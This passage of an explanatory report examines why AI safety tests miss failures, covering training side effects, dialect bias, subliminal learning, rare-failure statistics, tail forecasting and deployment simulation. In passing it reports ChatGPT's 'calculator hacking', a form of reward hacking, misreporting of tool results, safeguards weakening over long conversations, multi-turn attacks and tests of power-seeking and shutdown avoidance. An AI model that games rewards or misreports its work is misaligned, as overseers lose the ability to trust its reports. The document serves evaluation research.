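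In another experiment, researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a dataset that teaches short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while a different model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the total score might have concluded that Tülu 3 was bad at logic.

The most direct evidence comes from ablations, in which the team removed or added training examples and trained the model again. Tülu 3's training data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to disagree with users when appropriate, partly to reduce sycophancy. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did.

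Removing the 250 false-invention examples made the model deny fewer true facts, as did adding questions about real inventions with ordinary answers. Removing the rest of the disagreement dataset also reduced these denials, so the 250 examples had more effect in combination with the other data than alone. In all these experiments, the models correctly rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time. All of them would therefore have scored well on a test of the intended behaviour, although they differed in how often they denied true facts.

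Small datasets can have wide effects. Only 220 prompts trained Tülu 3 to identify Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, as its maker, and it sometimes identified Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too. Later training does not reliably remove such habits. Several of them were tracked through preference training and reinforcement learning, and some grew stronger and others weaker, but in general they did not disappear. They also persisted in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The ablations did not repeat the full reinforcement learning stage, so the size of each effect in a finished model is less certain than its direction.

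### The goblins in OpenAI's models

Reinforcement learning can also create accidental patterns. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such pattern, a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which became increasingly common in the company's models starting with GPT-5.1. No falling test score or odd training measurement drew attention to the habit.

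In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered. Its instructions called for playful language. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

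The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, but they were common in the kind of playful writing that the reward favoured.

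A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only within it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as example answers for further training, so that a rewarded habit becomes part of the data. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were relevant to the answer.

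OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, suppressed the habit without removing it from the model.

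OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence for the cause is less direct than the Tülu 3 ablations. Still, the concentration of the mentions, the scores and the parallel increase all fit the explanation.

The goblin metaphors were harmless, but they spread through a process that had little to do with the word's meaning. If a reward happened to favour overconfident medical advice, the same process could carry that overconfidence into other contexts and into the next model's training data. Overconfidence would also be harder to detect. Investigators could count uses of "goblin" because the word rarely appears in ordinary answers, but no single word identifies overconfidence, so a grader would have to judge each response. OpenAI needed several model releases to find the cause of the goblin habit, even though it was easy to count.

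The comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because developers penalise familiar harms during training and test for them before release, whereas nothing in the training discouraged goblins. The case is therefore most relevant to harmful habits that nobody has yet thought to penalise.

### Dialect prejudice that feedback training left in place

Post-training can also teach a good behaviour too narrowly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 versions of older language models, up to GPT-4. The researchers gave the models tweets in African American English or standard American English and measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer. Some tests used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its standard equivalent. None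 of these prompts mentioned race, but for comparison the researchers also asked the models about African Americans explicitly.

To see what human feedback had changed, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives linked explicitly with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked with the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast is large, although a comparison of two models cannot rule out other causes.

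The covert associations also affected decisions. Overall, the models that could do the task convicted hypothetical defendants 68.7% of the time when the only evidence was a text in African American English, and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had filtered data and collected feedback with explicit racism in mind. Common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach equal treatment of the two dialects, and the usual tests covered only explicit prejudice. A developer could therefore see test results improve and conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

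Newer models still show prejudice against African American English, though how strongly depends on the test method. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model) rate tweets on 12 traits. The models tended to rate the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when the two versions appeared side by side, as they might when a model ranks job applicants. Contrary to the earlier pattern, naming the dialect made the bias stronger. But naming a dialect is not quite the same as naming a race, so this does not show that explicit racial stereotypes have returned.

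Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found smaller effects in ten open models. They measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker of a sentence with adjectives relevant to housing, such as "reliable" or "shady". On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after a standard version of the same sentence. In the roommate scenario, all ten models showed this pattern. But the differences were only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" rose, which looks more like general uncertainty about unfamiliar text than a coherent stereotype.

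None of these retests included a current flagship commercial model, so they show that the problem outlasted the models of 2024 but not how large it is in the most widely used systems. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a related split in two open models, which refused more requests when users said they were Black but not when the instructions were in dialect. Both behaviours suggest that post-training had tied the models' caution to explicit words.

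The feedback process may add to the prejudice. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American language, and often scored these texts below their mainstream equivalents. Training against such a reward model would push the main model towards mainstream English even if the human raters had no such preference.

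### Traits passed on through unrelated data

OpenAI could find goblins in its training data by searching for the word. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any output that contains more than numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the teacher's instruction.

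Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their explanation applies only when the teacher and the student start from the same model. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers then also moves it towards the teacher's other dispositions.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the training method, the model and the system prompt. They mostly trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It did not appear in Llama 3.1. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training,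 but in only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. These conditions make the effect an unlikely explanation for a habit that appears everywhere, but they also mean that a test could miss it by using a different system prompt from the one used in training. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply to the GPT results.

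Other work suggests that a shared starting model may not always be necessary. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between different model families, and none of the defences they tried reliably detected the biases. Because they contain words, concise answers may carry faint hints of an opinion that lists of numbers cannot, so the mechanism may be different.

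Filtering out suspicious features is an obvious defence. Kim and Choi (2026) tested it in *A balloon effect* with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They told teacher models to love an animal or feel an emotion, then had them write in six formats without words, including numbers and punctuation. When a teacher used a character unusually often in a certain position, they banned it there and generated the text again. A new telltale character then appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of 24 comparison runs with neutral instructions. When they instead built the trait into a teacher by fine-tuning, the trait showed mainly in fragments of the animal's name, and banning the first fragment was enough to stop this.

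The bans reduced the preference that students picked up more than they reduced the differences in the data. After the widest ban, the numbers written by a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher were still 81% as different as before, but the students picked up only a quarter as much of the preference. Inspecting the filtered data would therefore have given a poor estimate of what a student would learn from it. A developer could train a student on the data and test it for the preference, but would have to suspect that preference first.

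## Failures too rare to appear in a test sample

A developer can test for the right failure, with realistic prompts and perfect grading, and still miss it because the test contains too few prompts. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas released models answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A failure that never occurs in the test can therefore occur daily after release, even if the model and the mix of prompts stay the same.

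### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and a tester samples n of them independently. Each conversation passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

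Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. The true rate could be much lower than the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

The table applies the rule to a service with a million conversations a day. The last column gives the chance that a test would reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

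| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 63% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | over 99.9% |

Clean results are also a poor way to choose between models. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tests without a failure, and a model ten times as reliable has a 99% chance.

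Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) study deployment simulation, in which a new model regenerates the answers in past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. To raise that chance to 95%, they would need about 30 million conversations.

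People may not recognise a new kind of failure from a single occurrence. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditing process would reliably notice one only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds of failure, they could rule out only kinds more common than about one in 35,000 (0.003%). The rule of three would have given a limit of one in 233,000. Imperfect grading also raises the limit. If a grader catches only half of all failures and finds none in n conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 6/n.

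### Why similar prompts count for less

Test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version provides less information than a new prompt would. For groups of m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is proportional to 1/n when the results are independent. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each result partly repeats the other m − 1 in its group. The effective number of tests therefore falls from n when ρ is 0 to n/m, or one per group, when ρ is 1.

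Suppose a developer writes 100 templates and makes 100 variants of each, and the correlation between results for variants of the same template is 0.5. The 10,000 tests then count as only 10,000/50.5, or about 198, independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%. At a million conversations a day, that would allow 15,000 daily failures rather than 300. Making 1,000 variants of each template would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 200. With 1,000 templates and ten variants of each, the same number of tests would count as about 1,800 independent tests, and the limit would fall to 0.16%.

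These limits are rough, because the exact limit for a test with no failures depends on how the failures cluster, not just on their correlation. Such a test can't be used to estimate the correlation, since all of its results are the same. Testers have to estimate it from failures they have already seen, which vary in how they respond to rewording. With Claude Haiku's sums, for example, one rewording changed nothing and another removed the failure. In tests of open models, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that ordinary rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Reworded prompts are therefore worth including in a test, but they are a poor substitute for different prompts.

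### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. The most often quoted requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

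In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that few projects could afford to test more than ten copies.

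Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from tests that found no failures. If a system has run for some time without failing and there is no other evidence about it, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. Such a system would therefore need to have already run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing to have an even chance of doing so for another billion.

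Testers who fix faults as they find them can still miss rare failures, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures rose from 22 times that average after the 40th failure to 70 times after the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers may need another long period without failures to be confident that it hasn't.

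Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and the developer's record on earlier products, helps, but not enough to demonstrate such extreme reliability. The aviation standard of the time did not set numerical requirements for software errors, because the available methods for measuring them were not considered reliable. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

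Much of this applies to language models. The arithmetic is the same, and test inputs still have to resemble those in use. A language model can also fail on one wording and handle a nearly identical one correctly, so success on hard prompts does not guarantee success on easier ones. And because developers often retrain and adjust their models, much of a record without failures may come from a version that users no longer have.

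The waiting time, however, is much less of an obstacle for chatbots. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check it in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their one-in-a-billion requirement falls to 16 days. They set this exception aside because aircraft software handles ten or more inputs a second. A chatbot fits the exception better, since developers can run many copies at once without waiting for users. Three million test conversations is a large but feasible number, and Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million.

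Butler and Finelli also warned that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, and that this can take longer than producing the answer. People would need 100,000 hours to judge three million conversations at two minutes each. A model can do this faster, but if it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms, and there may be only a handful of real failures mixed in with them.

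The reliability required also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Many chatbot failures, such as an unwanted mention of goblins, are tolerable at a rate of one in 10,000. For a failure that could help someone kill many people, even one in a billion may be too high when users send billions of prompts a day. For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Language model developers can similarly add separate filters or require human approval for dangerous actions, although someone must also measure how often these safeguards fail.

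### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Conventional software normally gives the same output when its input and internal state are the same. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

Angell and colleagues showed that failures can be too rare to appear in a test sample, using 313 harmful requests and five open models. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at the model's normal level of randomness, and an automated judge scored them all.

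| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests after 10,000 samples of each, even if the model were safe. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo show that the judge's error rate must have been lower than that, at least on their answers, but a lower rate could still inflate the results.

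This randomness makes failures harder to catch, but it also lets testers measure how likely each prompt is to cause one. A prompt that has produced only safe answers may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one, or a one-in-a-hundred chance. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these differences to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

The method starts with a sample of prompts from the same source as those expected in use. For each prompt, it measures the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would take a lot of computation, so most experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer, calculated directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token.

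Next, they convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They keep the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. In this theory, the maxima of many different distributions approach one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

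Finally, they extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release. Among n prompts, about one should lie in the top 1/n, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ = −(log n + b) / a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The size of the exponent falls by a third, and it is forecast to fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

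| Number of prompts | Probability of failure on the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

The developer would probably have seen no failures among the first 1,000 prompts, but could expect to encounter prompts on which the model fails fairly often. The same curve gives the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is especially likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

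### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared each forecast with the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before post-training.

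Across these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

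The method did better at forecasting how common especially dangerous prompts would be when none had appeared in the sample. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for essential information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

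The researchers also tested their forecasting method on behaviour that users do not deliberately provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from how it acts during a real task.

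Since only ten prompts determine the line, a different sample can give quite a different forecast. The sample may also be too small to include the part of the distribution where the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have been too expensive. Extending the line from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

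They also assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the sample. Even if they do, the method could miss a failure with a separate cause. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers misbehaviour, and the phrase has no effect on any other prompt, then the ten worst prompts in a sample of 1,000 will usually show no sign of it. The method also needs a definition of the behaviour before it can measure probabilities, so it is less useful for failures that nobody has imagined.

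### Oversampling risky conversations

If testers know which conversations are most likely to go wrong, they can test more of them and correct for this afterwards. In stratified sampling, they divide the conversations into groups, sample each group separately, and weight the results by each group's share of real use:

estimated failure rate = sum over groups of (share of real use) × (failure rate found in the group).

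Suppose all of a model's failures occur in medical conversations, which make up 1% of use, and one in 1,000 of those conversations contains a failure. The overall rate is one in 100,000, so a uniform sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one failure on average. If testers sample 50,000 medical conversations and 50,000 others, they can expect 50 failures, enough to estimate the medical failure rate fairly precisely. They can then multiply that rate by 1% to estimate the overall rate.

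If testers find no failures in 50,000 conversations from the other 99%, the failure rate there could still be 0.006%, six times the rate they have just estimated. Oversampling measures suspected risks more precisely but leaves fewer tests for risks that nobody suspects. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement to deployment simulation, but warn that it would still miss failures that arise from a model's new abilities if old conversations do not lead the model to use them.

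Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it:

estimated probability of harm = average of h(y) × P_original(y) / P_unsafe(y).

Here y is an answer sampled from the unsafe version, and h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version one time in five, then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 100 harmful answers. Their average weight is 1/2,000, so the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the testers would probably see no harmful answers.

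The unsafe version is the original model with a correction added to its internal activity as it writes. The correction is the average difference between the model's activity on unsafe examples and on safe ones. Mixing the two versions' word probabilities, or switching back to the original after the first few words, keeps the unsafe version close to the original. Otherwise a few answers with very large weights could dominate the estimate. The results matched those from ordinary sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models. The estimate can also be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original does produce.

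*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour using only a model's responses. The method reaches the rare behaviour through a series of less extreme ones. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and randomly changes them, accepting only changes that keep the response at least as extreme as the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10% of prompts, and 20% of the last set reaches the target behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

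Eshra and colleagues used this method to study excessively long responses in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and endless repetition in the ten open ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 responses. But a program generated the prompts by using another language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and switching to a different model for this step changed the estimates substantially. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

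## Test conversations that differ from real use

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot make up for the wrong mix of conversations. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 2% of long ones. If 5% of the conversations in a test are long, the developer will measure a failure rate of

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%.

If 30% of the conversations in use are long, the true rate is

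0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%,

which is more than three times as high. With a million test conversations, the margin of error around 0.195% would be only about 0.01 percentage points, so the developer would be very confident in the wrong figure.

The wrong mix can also make the worse of two models look better. A competing model that fails in 0.2% of short conversations and 1% of long ones would fail in 0.24% of conversations in this test, compared with 0.195% for the original model. But in use it would fail in 0.44% of conversations, compared with 0.67% for the original.

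A developer who knows that 30% of real conversations are long can correct these figures by weighting the results for long and short conversations to match, as in stratified sampling. This works only for differences that someone has thought to measure, and only if the test contains some conversations of each kind. A test of only single questions, for example, has no long conversations to reweight.

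### Prompts, turns, memory and tools

Developers write many test prompts by hand, which introduces arbitrary choices of format. Some prompts are multiple-choice questions, which few users send to a chatbot. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that results can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the answer options are arranged.

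Developers also commonly test models on real prompts that earlier models failed. OpenAI uses a collection of these, called Challenging Prompts, in the safety reports that accompany its models. GPT-5.1 gave an unsafe answer to 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but produced hateful content in only 38 of every 100,000 replies in ChatGPT. The gap is deliberate, because the test is meant to show how a model handles difficult prompts.

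Developers can be misled if they assume that a change in this score means a similar change in what users will see. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 failed on more of the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing than GPT-5 did (4.1% compared with 1.8%), but failed less often in ChatGPT (19.7 per 100,000 replies compared with 35.2). Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of the extremism prompts, but the rate of extremist content in ChatGPT rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

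Tests also often stop after one reply. After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI gave no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the safeguards weaken.

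Long conversations would fail more often even if the safeguards did not weaken, because they contain more replies. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 20 replies is about 2% (1 − 0.999^20). That alone would account for the difference between short and long conversations in the example above. The weakening that OpenAI described raises the failure rate further, and a test of opening messages misses both effects.

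In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for designing and reporting safety tests. According to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. One recommendation is to test whole conversations, because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. In an example described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people.

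In Anthropic's method, a second model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time. A conversation fails if any of the tested model's replies is inappropriate. The company recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, but most real requests are harmless, and a person in crisis needs more than a refusal.

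Simulated users let developers test long conversations, but someone has to choose the scenarios, and the failure rate applies only to those scenarios. The rate also depends on how many turns the developer allows, because one bad reply is enough to fail. The extra turns still matter. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found that some models completed harmful tasks about twice as often when a simulated attacker built up to the goal over several turns.

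Some warning signs do not appear in any single conversation. A user may hint at an intention to harm someone in one chat, then ask a question that seems ordinary in another. A test that starts every conversation without earlier context cannot show whether the model connects the two. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%.

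OpenAI ran these tests itself and does not give the starting levels. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI had earlier claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A model that already gives safe responses 95% of the time cannot give 50% more of them. The two sets of tests therefore probably differed in difficulty or in how they measured success, and neither figure shows how often ChatGPT fails in real long conversations.

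A test that leaves out a model's tools can miss a failure completely. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. A text-only test would find a rate of zero because the model would have no browser to misuse. Tools that always work can also make a test too easy, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

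### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Deployment simulation avoids most of these differences by taking its test inputs from real use. Williams and colleagues select user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They discard everything after the selected message and remove identifying information from the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. If the selected message is the twentieth in a conversation, the model sees all the earlier exchanges, as it would in use.

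An automated audit then searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour. The team adds any new kinds to its list and finalises the instructions that a grading model will use to assess each one. The share of simulated replies flagged for each kind becomes the forecast for real use. If OpenAI releases the model, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecasts.

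The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts covered 20 categories, including harassment, encouraging emotional dependence, inventing facts and misreporting tool results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

Only the GPT-5.4 test was blind, because the team already had the real results for the three older models when it ran their simulations. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. It did not look at the results from real use until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind.

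### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts on 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

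Forecasting the actual rates is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. If the real rate were 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a median error would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but much of this may only reflect lasting differences between categories of failure. For example, ChatGPT invents facts far more often than it praises extremists.

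A developer can forecast failure rates without simulation by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the previous one. On the team's main measure, deployment simulation did no better overall than this assumption. Its error was smaller in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average error was not lower. The table shows some of its successes and failures, with all figures per 100,000 replies.

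| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
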